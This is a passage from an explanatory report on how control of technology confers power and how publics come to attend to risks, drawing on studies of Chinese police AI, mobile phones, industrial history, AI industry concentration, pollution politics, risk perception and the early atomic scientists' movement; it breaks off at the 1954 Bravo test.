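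Increasing the police's stock of AI by one standard deviation (a typical gap between a place and the average) cut the effect of such weather by a quarter. When the police had also bought surveillance cameras, it cut the effect by about half. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the police had no clear effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect modern or well-run local governments.

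Although the weather is random, the police's purchases of AI were not, and a city that bought more may have tightened its control in other ways too. The basic estimate also just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero in about one study in twenty. The counts of unrest come from news reports in a country that censors the news. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that their results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are.

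Two further results fit the theory that machines can reduce the number of people a ruler needs. Police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought the technology, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. Two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company selling the technology had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. Some of these were for shops and other private customers. Such companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. So the police's demand for control helped fund better technology, some of which other governments could buy. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

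### Mobile phones and the internet

A basic mobile phone lets people talk to one another without going through a newspaper or a state broadcaster. In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2019) studied whether this led to more protests across Africa between 1998 and 2012. Phone companies tend to build masts first in cities, which have more protests anyway. To separate the effect of phones from that of cities, the economists used differences in lightning, which damages phone equipment and so slowed the spread of coverage in stormy areas.

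*Liberation Technology*, the economists' own summary in Microeconomic Insights, estimates that when a country's economic growth fell by about 4 percentage points, protests per head rose by 8% to 23% more in an area with full mobile phone coverage than in an area with none. The estimate varies with the list of protests used. Phones had no effect in good economic times. They seem to have helped people act on existing grievances, about half by spreading information and half by letting people coordinate. The effects were larger in undemocratic countries and where the state had captured the traditional media.

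Stormy areas had no unusual pattern of protest before phones arrived, which suggests that lightning doesn't affect protests in some other way. Journalists may also hear about more protests in places with phones, which would inflate the counts, but a survey that asked Africans whether they had taken part in protests gave similar results. A bigger limitation is that nearly all of this happened before smartphones were common. The phones people had then could make calls and send texts, and they gave governments far less to monitor than smartphones do.

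*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), by Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, matched maps of 3G coverage with Gallup surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. As mobile internet spread, approval of governments fell on average, and in Europe governing parties lost votes while populist parties gained them. Approval fell only where the government didn't censor the internet, and it fell further where the government censored the press. The main difficulty is that companies chose which regions to connect first, and people there may have been turning against their governments for other reasons. Lower approval also doesn't necessarily mean less power, since an unpopular government keeps its power until somebody can remove it.

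### Mills, factory wages and the cotton gin

These studies all cover a few years and mostly measure votes, violence or protest. Economic power can take generations to shift, and the only evidence on such slow changes comes from historical cases, with no similar country that lacked the new machine to compare against. In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson use several of these cases to argue that new machines have often enriched their owners long before anyone else.

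By 1086 England had about 6,000 watermills. Many lords made their unfree tenants bring their grain to the lord's mill and leave part of it as payment. In 1191 a churchman called Herbert built a windmill near Bury St Edmunds, where the abbey had mills to protect. The abbot was furious and sent men to destroy it, but Herbert had already pulled it down. Historians disagree about how typical this was. John Langdon has argued that many peasants could use an independent mill or grind at home, so lords had to compete for their custom. English wages rose strongly only after the Black Death of 1348–49 had killed at least a third of the population and made workers scarce. Milling rights were valuable, but plentiful labour probably did more to keep peasants poor.

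The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. He named this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in 1845. In the next 60 years wages grew faster than output. Gregory Clark's figures show larger gains for workers in the early period, partly because he measured prices differently. The causes are disputed too. Allen emphasises that industry needed much new capital, which raised profits at the expense of wages until investment caught up. Others point to war with France, expensive food and a fast-growing population. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on politics. Parliament banned trade unions until 1824, and most working men couldn't vote until 1867 or later.

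Eli Whitney patented his cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from the seeds, in 1794. American planters produced a few thousand bales of cotton in 1790 and about 4 million in 1860. Over the same period the number of enslaved people in the United States grew from about 700,000 to almost 4 million. Whitney earned little from the gin. He and his partner wanted two fifths of the cotton as their fee, but the machine was simple and planters copied it. This spread the gin to many users, but it still concentrated power because those users were slaveholders and the gin made slavery more profitable for them.

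Economic historians agree that cotton and slavery expanded together but dispute how much of this the cotton gin caused, since British factories were also demanding far more cotton. They also disagree about why the average enslaved worker picked roughly four times as much cotton a day by 1860 as in 1800. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode attribute the increase mainly to new varieties of cotton that were easier to pick, while Edward Baptist attributes it to systematic torture. The law already let planters own people before the gin was invented, just as other laws gave lords their milling rights and stopped factory workers from organising.

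### AI in 2026

Few companies can afford to develop the most capable AI. Three American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest models that the public can use. Amazon plans to invest about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion (Fortune, October 2026, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*). Together, that is as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*). Much of the money goes into data centres.

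Computing capacity is also very uneven between countries. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee.

*Use* of AI, by contrast, has spread faster than that of almost any earlier technology. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), and Alphabet said in October that more than a billion people use its Gemini app each month. But a ChatGPT user, much like a tenant with a gas boiler, benefits from the technology while somebody else decides which model to install and when to change it.

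Open-weight models also spread some of the control. Their developers publish the files that make up the model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it, and the developer can't take it back. The best ones are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the best open-weight model in early December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot.

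None of these figures measures power directly, because the big companies compete with one another and a company can spend $200 billion badly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a Delphi study, a survey in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own. It ran for three rounds in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. For each of 24 risks, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic.

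| Risk | Mean severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | not among the five risks above 10% |

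Power centralisation came fourth, but the gap of 0.02 points between it and the top three is too small to be meaningful. A separate question asked each expert to pick the three risks that worried them most, and power centralisation came second, with 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks, with 26.8%. The experts expected ordinary, affordable safeguards to reduce the danger from competition by more than half, but the danger from power centralisation by only about two fifths. According to one expert, this is because the companies developing AI are often the ones best placed to benefit from centralisation, which technical fixes can't easily change.

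The 18% covers more than the chance that AI lets somebody kill millions of people. Saeri and colleagues also counted a loss of more than $100 billion or severe damage to democracy or rights as catastrophic, and their category includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as concentrated power. The experts rated only risks they said they knew about, and some had volunteered for the study, so they may worry more than their colleagues. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than people with good forecasting records do. The ratings are better evidence that AI specialists take concentration of power about as seriously as weapons than that the true probability is near 18%.

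### How far control gives power

The argument for public awareness begins with the claim that a powerful technology gives power to whoever controls it. The German case supports this most clearly, because the radio network stayed much the same while its controller changed, and the effect on the Nazi vote changed direction. The Chinese case also supports it, though the size of the effect is less certain. But control has to mean the ability to decide how the technology is used, which is narrower than ownership. Whitney held the patent on the cotton gin and African phone companies owned the masts, yet neither could decide what people did with the technology. The Weimar government could decide who spoke on the radio, and Chinese police can decide whom to look for.

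The measured effects are mostly modest: a few points of the vote, a tenth of the perpetrators, a quarter of the effect of the weather. Effects of this size could still decide a close election or stop a protest before it grows. The measurements also leave out anything that affected a whole country equally. A German without a radio could read Hitler's speech in the next day's newspaper or hear about it from a relative, and a comparison between districts would miss that influence.

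The company behind a popular chatbot has the kind of control that the Nazis had over German radio. It can change the answers that hundreds of millions of people get, much faster than the Nazis could replace a radio station's staff. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer is closer to the Africans who had basic phones, but can also use the model to do things that those phones couldn't.

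## Which risks deserve public attention, and which get it

The companies behind popular chatbots have the kind of power that might justify a public campaign, but so do the owners of dams, pesticide factories and virus laboratories. The public can't follow all of them, newspapers have limited space, and members of parliament have limited time. Anyone who wants to raise public awareness of technological risks therefore has to choose which ones to focus on.

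### Five tests for a public campaign

Five questions help to decide whether a risk merits a campaign:

1. Is the harm large or irreversible?
2. Do other people bear losses that the controllers escape?
3. Do the controllers know more than the public?
4. Could public pressure change the outcome?
5. Can campaigners publicise the risk without spreading the danger?

A campaign that will probably fail can still be worthwhile if the harm it might prevent is great enough. For example, a campaign with a 1 in 100 chance of removing a 1 in 1,000 risk of 10 million deaths would save 100 lives on average, while one with an even chance of preventing 20 deaths from gas boilers would save 10. But the odds of the larger disaster are a guess, whereas coroners can count boiler deaths. If the true risk is 1 in 100,000, the first campaign would save only one life on average. Irreversible harm deserves extra weight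 because people can't correct their mistakes afterwards.

Who bears the losses matters because people who control a technology already have a reason to prevent harm to themselves. *Risk And Control* (2025), an essay from the Dutch research centre 4TU.Ethics and Technology, uses chemicals as an example of risks that fall on people who don't control them. Everybody comes into contact with chemicals, but a small group of experts decides which risks are acceptable, and people who live beside chemical plants have little say.

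If the people who control a technology know more about it than the public does, outsiders can't be sure how large the harm is, so it makes more sense to start by demanding the data than by announcing a catastrophe. Some dangers, though, are under nobody's control. A huge volcanic eruption could kill millions of people, but campaigners could only press governments to prepare for it.

The table applies the tests to four cases, with nuclear testing assessed as of the 1950s and the others as of 2026. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made yet, would consist of mirror-image versions of the molecules found in ordinary life. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models.

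| Test | Atmospheric nuclear tests | Genetically modified crops | Mirror bacteria | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large or irreversible harm? | Yes. Fallout slightly raised the cancer risk of a huge number of people, and nobody could recall it. | Mostly no. Studies have found no special danger in eating approved crops, though their genes can spread to other plants. | Possibly extreme. They might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. | Possibly extreme. Experts disagree widely about the odds. |
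| Losses that controllers escape? | Yes. Governments gained weapons, while islanders near the test sites got the heaviest fallout. | Partly. Organic farmers can lose sales if modified pollen reaches their fields. | Mostly no. The makers could catch the same infections. | Partly. Fraud victims and displaced workers bear losses that executives escape, but a system that nobody could control would threaten executives too. |
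| Controllers know more? | Yes. Governments kept much of the fallout data secret. | Partly. Companies run many safety trials, but independent scientists have studied the crops for decades. | Mostly no. Scientists in the field published their own warning. | Yes. Companies test models that outsiders have never seen. |
| Could public pressure help? | Yes. Only a few governments tested bombs, and most of them faced voters. | Yes. Shops and governments can refuse the crops. | Probably, but a few funders and laboratories could stop the work without it. | Partly. A few companies lead, but rivals abroad may carry on. |
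| Safe to publicise? | Yes. Nobody can build a bomb from knowing what is in milk. | Yes. The crops are of little use to an attacker. | Only in outline. Detailed methods could help somebody make them. | Mostly. General warnings give little away, but detailed methods of misuse do not belong in them. |

A campaign is pointless if the harm is trivial or if nobody can influence it, whatever the other answers are, so counting the yeses would be a mistake. The answers also depend on values. For example, someone who cares mainly about corporate control of seeds would rate genetically modified crops higher than someone who cares mainly about health.

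Nuclear tests are the clearest case for a public campaign. Mirror bacteria might do far more harm, but the people able to make them have strong reasons of their own to stop, so informing scientists, funders and regulators may be enough. Frontier AI is harder to judge because the companies developing it hold much of the evidence about how dangerous it is. Genetically modified crops have the weakest case on health grounds, yet some of the largest campaigns have targeted them, so public attention evidently depends on more than the strength of the case.

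### How a risk stays off the agenda

In their 1962 article *Two Faces of Power*, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that Dahl's studies of power missed issues that were kept off the agenda. A researcher who only counted votes at a tenants' meeting, for example, would not notice that the landlord had kept his boiler from being discussed. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they called this practice "nondecision-making" and defined it as limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths and political procedures.

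Matthew Crenson looked for real examples in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Lukes (2021) describes in *Power* how Crenson compared East Chicago and Gary, two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962.

East Chicago had several steel companies, while U.S. Steel had built Gary and dominated it. Crenson concluded that U.S. Steel delayed action on air pollution for years while hardly taking part in the debate. People expected the company to object, so for a long time nobody raised the issue. When activists eventually did, the company's executives would nod sympathetically, agree that the pollution was terrible and do nothing. One activist said he would have preferred a fight. The threat of state or federal action finally helped put the issue on the agenda,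 but by Crenson's account U.S. Steel still influenced the content of the new rules.

Gary also had a strong party organisation and East Chicago did not, so the comparison can't separate the company's effect from the party's. Crenson therefore also used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. He found that air pollution tended to get less political attention where industry had a reputation for power. Strong parties generally held the issue back too, because they preferred benefits they could give to particular supporters, and clean air goes to everyone. But where industry seemed powerful, a strong party improved the issue's chances, apparently because the party could bargain with industry over it. If that was also true in Gary, the party is unlikely to explain the delay, which strengthens the case against U.S. Steel.

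Reputation is an imperfect measure of power, though, since leaders may have called industry powerful partly because it had escaped pollution rules. Crenson also found that cities concerned with business development tended to ignore dirty air, which could reflect the residents' own priorities.

Silence can come from fear or from agreement. Bachrach and Baratz illustrate this with an armed sentry who orders a man to halt. The sentry has power over the man if he stops because he is afraid of being shot, but the gun makes no difference if he is a soldier who stops because he believes in obeying sentries. Similarly, a Gary councillor might have kept quiet because he feared layoffs or because he thought smoke meant prosperity.

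The sociologist Steven Lukes would also ask where the councillor got that belief. The blog post *Lukes on power* (2010) explains his view that the powerful can lead people to act willingly against their own basic interests. To show this, a researcher needs evidence of what people would otherwise have wanted. Lukes considers Gary an easy case because people would rather not be poisoned, provided clean air doesn't put them out of work. In a city with one dominant employer, residents could reasonably have worried about losing their jobs.

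Geoffrey Debnam argued in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) that Bachrach and Baratz had confused covert control with the general bias of a political system. The distinction matters to campaigners because a journalist can expose a pollution report that a company hid, but if nobody thought to commission one, campaigners first have to persuade people that the pollution is a problem.

### Why the people at risk don't organise

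People may know about a danger, object to it and still do very little. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose five factories each save 2 million a year by not fitting filters, and the smoke costs a million residents 30 each. The residents lose 30 million and the factories gain only 10 million. But each factory can spend 200,000 on a lobbyist and still keep 1.8 million. A resident who spends her evenings campaigning makes almost no difference to the result, and if her neighbours succeed without her, she gets the clean air anyway.

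Olson cited an index of groups and individuals that had reported lobbying the US Congress in the late 1940s. Of the 1,247 organisations in it, 825 represented business. Many industry groups were small. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Consumers, taxpayers and people with an interest in peace had no comparable lobby. These figures don't measure how much influence the groups had, and Olson limited his claim accordingly. He thought particular industries had disproportionate power over questions that mattered especially to them, but not that business as a whole controlled national policy.

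Olson's theory alone does not easily explain why the United States passed its main environmental laws around 1970, since they imposed costs on well-organised industries for the benefit of nearly everyone. Olson said that his theory suited economic groups better than causes driven by ideals. He also noted that if people expect an infinitely large benefit, it can be rational for each of them to contribute, however small their effect. He was thinking of people who hope to create a utopia, but the same logic applies to people who believe they are preventing the end of the world. This may help explain why small groups campaigned on catastrophic risks long before most voters cared.

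### What the oil company knew

Controllers can also influence attention by giving the public a less accurate picture than they have themselves. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes measured such a gap in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). They reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications from Exxon and, after its 1999 merger with Mobil, ExxonMobil. They compared the 16 temperature projections they found, in documents dating from 1977 to 2003, with the warming that followed.

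Between 63% and 83% of the projections matched the observed warming within the margin of uncertainty. On average, they forecast 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade. Company scientists also expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, which was about right. Yet an earlier study by Supran and Oreskes found that most of Mobil's and ExxonMobil's public communications on the subject promoted doubt.

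The projections by ExxonMobil's scientists were about as good as those of academic and government scientists, and five of the twelve documents containing them were published papers. A determined reader could have found much of the science in a library, but most voters don't read climate journals and were more likely to see the company's advertisements. Two of the three researchers who compared the projections with temperatures have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, so they have a side in the dispute. However, anyone can check their comparison by repeating the calculation.

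The case also shows that those who control a technology can benefit from public ignorance without keeping secrets. Making a settled scientific question look open may be enough.

### What makes a risk frightening

Even without pressure from companies or governments, people wouldn't worry about risks in proportion to the deaths they cause. In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, put nuclear power first, while a group of 15 experts put it 20th. The League members ranked X-rays 22nd, while the experts ranked them 7th.

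The League members thought that nuclear power killed very few people in an ordinary year but could be disastrous in a bad one, so their ratings didn't simply reflect a mistake about the number of deaths. Slovic found two main patterns in people's ratings. People felt more *dread* towards risks that seemed uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal, unfairly shared and capable of killing many people at once. They also distinguished familiar risks from those that seemed new, invisible or slow to show their effects. Experts paid much closer attention to annual deaths. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* gives journalists the example of a plane crash, which frightens people more than heart disease does, even though heart disease kills far more people, because those deaths happen one at a time.

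Dread is a better guide to which risks deserve attention than a comparison with death rates suggests. People tend to dread risks that could be catastrophic or are shared unfairly, and these qualities bear on how large the harm could be and whether the people who control a technology escape the losses. Newness is a less useful guide. Genetically modified crops seemed new and hard to understand, which gave people reason to ask for evidence but did not make the crops dangerous to eat. Coal smoke is familiar and kills gradually, so people fear it less than they should.

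*The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), by Roger Kasperson and colleagues, describes what happens after the first reaction to an event. Scientists, reporters, officials and campaigners select and interpret the facts they pass on, which can raise or lower public concern. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania caused no detectable deaths from radiation, but it led to expensive new rules throughout the American nuclear industry. Kasperson's account explains such cases well, but it can also explain the opposite outcome after the fact. It is much less helpful for predicting whether the next accident will cause a national scare or disappear from the news within a week.

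Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) describes one way that a scare can grow. Suppose several neighbours have each seen weak evidence about a chemical dump. The first says that it is dangerous, and the second agrees. The third has seen evidence that it is safe, but he trusts their judgment more than his own and agrees too. The fourth now hears three people say the dump is dangerous, although only two of them are relying on their own evidence. A fifth has doubts but keeps quiet because she doesn't want to seem indifferent to children's health. As people talk more about the dump, it comes to mind more easily and the danger seems more likely.

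Kuran and Sunstein gave the example of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a chemical dump, where a scare in 1978 helped bring about a national law on toxic waste. They argued that fear had gone well beyond the evidence. But the chemicals were real, and residents had struggled to get officials to take them seriously. A cascade can spread an accurate warning as well as a false one, and people inside it may find it hard to tell which they have heard. It can also produce false calm, if each neighbour takes the others' silence to mean they know the dump is safe.

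In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argued that people neglect extremely rare catastrophes because no recent example comes to mind, and that they often feel less for millions of victims than for one person whose name they know. Lawsuits don't help much either, because after such a catastrophe there may be nobody left to sue and no court to hear the case.

This is compatible with Slovic's finding that volunteers gave catastrophic potential a lot of weight, because his team put nuclear power on a list and asked about it. People rarely get such prompts in everyday life. A person may be very concerned about an engineered pandemic when an interviewer brings it up, then not think about it again for a year, so she is unlikely to have it in mind when she votes. If Wiener is right, campaigns are most needed for dangers that have never happened, which are also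 the ones for which campaigners have the least evidence.

### Warnings that help attackers

In *Information Hazards* (2011), Bostrom defined an *information hazard* as a risk that comes from spreading true information. For example, publishing the genetic sequence of a deadly virus could help somebody make the virus. A general idea can be hazardous even without instructions, and so can drawing attention to facts that are already public.

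Al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons is a real example of the last danger. In a 1999 memo that journalists later found on a computer in Kabul, the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had only become aware of these weapons because its enemies kept saying how easily somebody could make them. Al-Qaeda then started a small biological weapons programme but never carried out a biological attack. This suggests that interest alone isn't enough, though a more capable group might have got further.

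Silence can also give information away, so suddenly going quiet about a subject that has already attracted attention may not hide much. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Stalin also had spies, so the letter probably wasn't decisive.

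Most people don't need technical details to support a safeguard. Voters can ask for inspections of laboratories without knowing how to alter a virus. Campaigners can describe the danger in general terms, publish the proposed rule, and show the details only to people who have to check them. Sceptics will still want to see the evidence. Independent scientists can read it and vouch for it, but that works only if the public trusts them.

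### Warnings that start a race

A warning can also persuade governments or companies to build the dangerous technology before somebody else does. Whether this happens depends largely on what the audience learns. Karnofsky's friend, for example, hears only that AI will be powerful and wants the right country to get it first.

Suppose a government values winning a technological race at 100 and expects a 10% chance that the technology will cause a disaster, with a loss of 500. On average, racing is worth 90 minus 50, or 40, so the government races. If a public campaign raises its estimate of the chance of disaster to 20%, racing is worth 80 minus 100, or minus 20, and the government would rather not race. But if the campaign only convinces the government that winning is worth 200, racing is worth 180 minus 50, or 130, which makes it much more attractive.

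Suppose the government also expects to lose 60 if a rival wins. It may race even after the effective warning, because losing 20 is better than losing 60. A warning in one country may therefore not be enough. The rival has to believe it too, or the two governments need an agreement that each can check. Campaigners should also be careful about publicising what the winner would gain.

### Overreaction

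A frightened public may demand a precaution that does more harm than the danger it is meant to prevent. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant, Japan shut down all its reactors and burned more imported fuel, which made electricity more expensive. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019) that people then used less heating, and that the extra deaths in cold weather outnumbered those from the accident. Their comparison shows that a precaution can also kill people, but it doesn't prove that keeping every reactor running would have been safer, because they couldn't observe whether the shutdown prevented another accident.

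Risk And Control discusses a similar problem with PFAS, a large family of chemicals that build up in the environment and in people's bodies. Some PFAS are useful in low-carbon energy technologies, so a ban might reduce one danger while prolonging another. 4TU.Ethics and Technology describes the general worry as paralysis, because a rule that forbids everything that might cause serious harm forbids nearly everything, including many safeguards.

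These examples count against campaigns that only call for a halt, but less so against campaigns for a specific measure that experts can compare with the alternatives, such as a filter, an inspection or a limit on the most dangerous experiments. Keeping the public ignorant also does harm. Gary's residents, for example, breathed dirty air for 13 years after East Chicago had acted.

### Whether the public can judge

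The American journalist Walter Lippmann doubted that ordinary citizens could judge most public questions. In *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925), he argued that people know the world mainly through simplified pictures in their heads and lack the time and information to correct them. No citizen can be an expert on tariffs, sewers and foreign treaties all at once. Lippmann wanted specialists to supply facts to the officials who made decisions. He thought the public's job was to step in during a crisis and support whichever side seemed more willing to follow fair rules.

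The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of Lippmann's diagnosis but rejected his remedy. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he defined a public as everyone affected so seriously by other people's dealings that they need some way to control the consequences. The wearer of a shoe knows best that it pinches, he wrote, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. He argued that experts who lose touch with the public start to serve their own interests. Dewey thought that better reporting and open discussion could make the public more capable than Lippmann expected.

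John Dewey argued that the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches. Residents near a chemical plant, for example, may notice a smell or a rash long before an inspector visits. But people would notice no harm from mirror bacteria until it was too late, so for dangers like that they depend on specialists to tell them there is a problem.

But the public can help without estimating the odds of a catastrophe. Citizens can ask whether the people who assess a danger also profit from it, whether anyone outside has seen the data, and who will bear the losses if something goes wrong. Asking these questions is close to the job Lippmann himself left to the public, and it takes much less knowledge than deciding which experiments a laboratory should run.

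### Whom talk of catastrophe serves

Critics of AI companies object instead that warnings of catastrophe help those companies. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* that a company which calls its product capable of destroying civilisation is also advertising the product's power. Strict licences and expensive safety checks could then keep out smaller competitors. They also argue that the public hears less about the energy and water that data centres use, the workers who lose out and the companies' use of other people's data.

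Employees of leading AI companies, with help from two nonprofits, organised a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,300 people signed. It asks the US government to support an international effort to slow down the most advanced AI. In *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) worries that such an arrangement would make the companies indispensable, since they would help define the dangers and write the rules.

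A company can profit from a warning that is true. A firm that sells smoke alarms benefits when people fear fire, but fire is still a real danger. Luccioni and LaCroix acknowledge that some of the field's most revered researchers have issued warnings too, and many of them have no AI product to sell. AI companies also don't act as if every safety rule would enrich them. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. The bill would have applied only to very expensive models, so it would not have covered most small developers.

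Researchers have since tested by experiment whether talk of catastrophe crowds out concern about present harms. Luccioni and LaCroix's own description of 2026 gives some reason to doubt that it does. They report that opposition to data centres has become one of the most bipartisan issues in American politics, and that New York State and Thailand have temporarily halted construction of them. Crenson's finding that one issue can push out another makes the worry reasonable, but he studied business development and clean air, which people saw as competing goals. People who already distrust AI companies may easily worry about both electricity bills and loss of control of AI.

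Scott's point about who defines the dangers is harder to answer. If only the companies have tested their most capable models, a government that takes the risk seriously has to ask them how large it is. Independent inspectors with access to the models and the test results would let governments rely less on the companies' word. They could also examine energy use and the treatment of personal data, which would help the people who think talk of catastrophe has gone too far.

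## Nuclear weapons: scientists, fallout and the test ban, 1945 to 1963

In 1945, many of the scientists who knew most about the danger of atomic weapons wanted outsiders to know about it too. They had worked on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, and they spent two years warning Congress and the public. They wanted civilian control of atomic energy in the United States and an international system of control, but got only the first. A later campaign against radioactive fallout from bomb tests preceded the first treaty to limit nuclear testing, though historians still disagree about how much the campaign contributed to the treaty.

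### The atomic scientists

For two months after Hiroshima, Manhattan Project scientists said little in public because the War Department had asked them not to. On 3 October 1945, the department released the May-Johnson bill on peacetime atomic research. Many scientists thought it would make military control and wartime secrecy permanent. By the end of the month, people from every major project laboratory had met in Washington and founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which later became the Federation of American Scientists.

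Most of the scientists in the movement were young. According to *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004), only six of the 23 delegates at the federation's Washington office that November were 35 or older. J. Robert Oppenheimer and most other laboratory leaders stayed out of the movement because they already advised the government. Gwynne reports in *When Physics Faced the Darkest Part of Reality* that some senior scientists thought grassroots politics inappropriate and preferred to work directly with officials.

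The members lobbied Congress, lectured, broadcast and wrote for newspapers. Scientists in Chicago founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which in 1947 put a clock on its cover, set at seven minutes to midnight. The movement's best-known book, *One World or None* (1946), collected essays by Albert Einstein, Oppenheimer and others, including one that described an atomic bomb exploding over Manhattan. The members usually argued that other countries would soon have the bomb, that no defence against it would work, and that an international body therefore had to control atomic energy.

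The May-Johnson bill was effectively dead by December 1945. Senator Brien McMahon's alternative became law in August 1946 and put atomic energy under a civilian commission. The historian Richard Rhodes told Gwynne that this was "a real victory" for scientists trying to get through to Congress. It was less clearly a victory for public awareness, because the scientists had lobbied politicians in person and the May-Johnson bill stalled within about two months, before *One World or None* was published. Some of President Truman's advisers also disliked that bill because it gave him too little control over the commission. The McMahon Act also kept the strict secrecy that the scientists had opposed.

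Efforts to put atomic energy under international control failed. In March 1946 an American committee proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run the most dangerous plants. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman sent to present the plan at the United Nations, added punishments for violators that no country could veto. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and wanted the United States to give up its bombs first.

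In *The Politics of Failure*, a study of opinion polls and government documents, Graham (1989) concludes that public opinion put international control on the American agenda over the objections of powerful officials. But he also thinks public opinion helped turn the committee's plan into Baruch's version, which was almost impossible to negotiate. Even a perfect American campaign might have made no difference, because Stalin was already building a bomb and wasn't accountable to American voters.

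By 1950 the movement had nearly run out of money, and accusations of communism had frightened many of its members. The House Committee on Un-American Activities spent years pursuing the physicist Edward Condon, head of the National Bureau of Standards, over alleged links to spies, but nobody ever proved anything against him. Drueding describes memos in which the movement told its people to keep political opinions carefully separate from scientific facts.

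### What the public knew in 1946

Researchers surveyed Americans in June and August 1946, before and after two bomb tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Crutchfield, Campbell and colleagues (1947) reported the full results in *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs*, and Eberhart (1947) summarised them for the *Bulletin*. The table also includes a Gallup poll from October 1945 on salience.

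| What the surveys measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Awareness of the bomb | 98% had heard of it |
| Understanding of the proposed remedy | A third couldn't say what the United Nations was for, even in general terms |
| Concern | A quarter said they were worried, and half were not at all worried |
| Salience | 2% named control of the bomb as the country's most important problem for the next year, against 42% for jobs |
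| Views on policy | A large majority of those asked opposed giving the United Nations control of the bomb |

Most people accepted the scientists' first point, and only 2% thought that other countries would never be able to make the bomb. Fewer accepted the second. Only a quarter thought no defence was possible, while well over a third believed the United States would develop one before anyone else had the bomb. The public rejected the third point, United Nations control, which most people took to mean giving the secret away to foreigners, although many had just said that foreigners would soon work it out for themselves.

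Ignorance of the danger doesn't explain why so few people worried, since only one in seven of the unworried said the bomb posed no threat. Most of the rest said they couldn't do anything about it, they were too busy, or it was a job for the government or the scientists. One man knew that the bomb could wipe out cities, "but I let the government worry about it". Eberhart doubted that repeating the facts would make people much more concerned.

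Gallup polls reported in Time also showed regret about the bomb alongside support for building more. The share of Americans who thought developing the bomb had been a good idea fell from 69% in September 1945 to 55%, while the share who wanted to keep making bombs rose from 61% in May 1946 to 70%.

None of these surveys can show what the scientists' campaign added. Nearly everyone would have heard about Hiroshima without it. Graham found that support for international control was almost 10 percentage points higher among people who had heard of Baruch's plan than among the general public, but those people may already have been better educated or more interested in foreign affairs.

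### Bravo and the fallout campaign

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini. Radioactive ash fell on Marshall Islanders and on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat about 85 miles away. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died.

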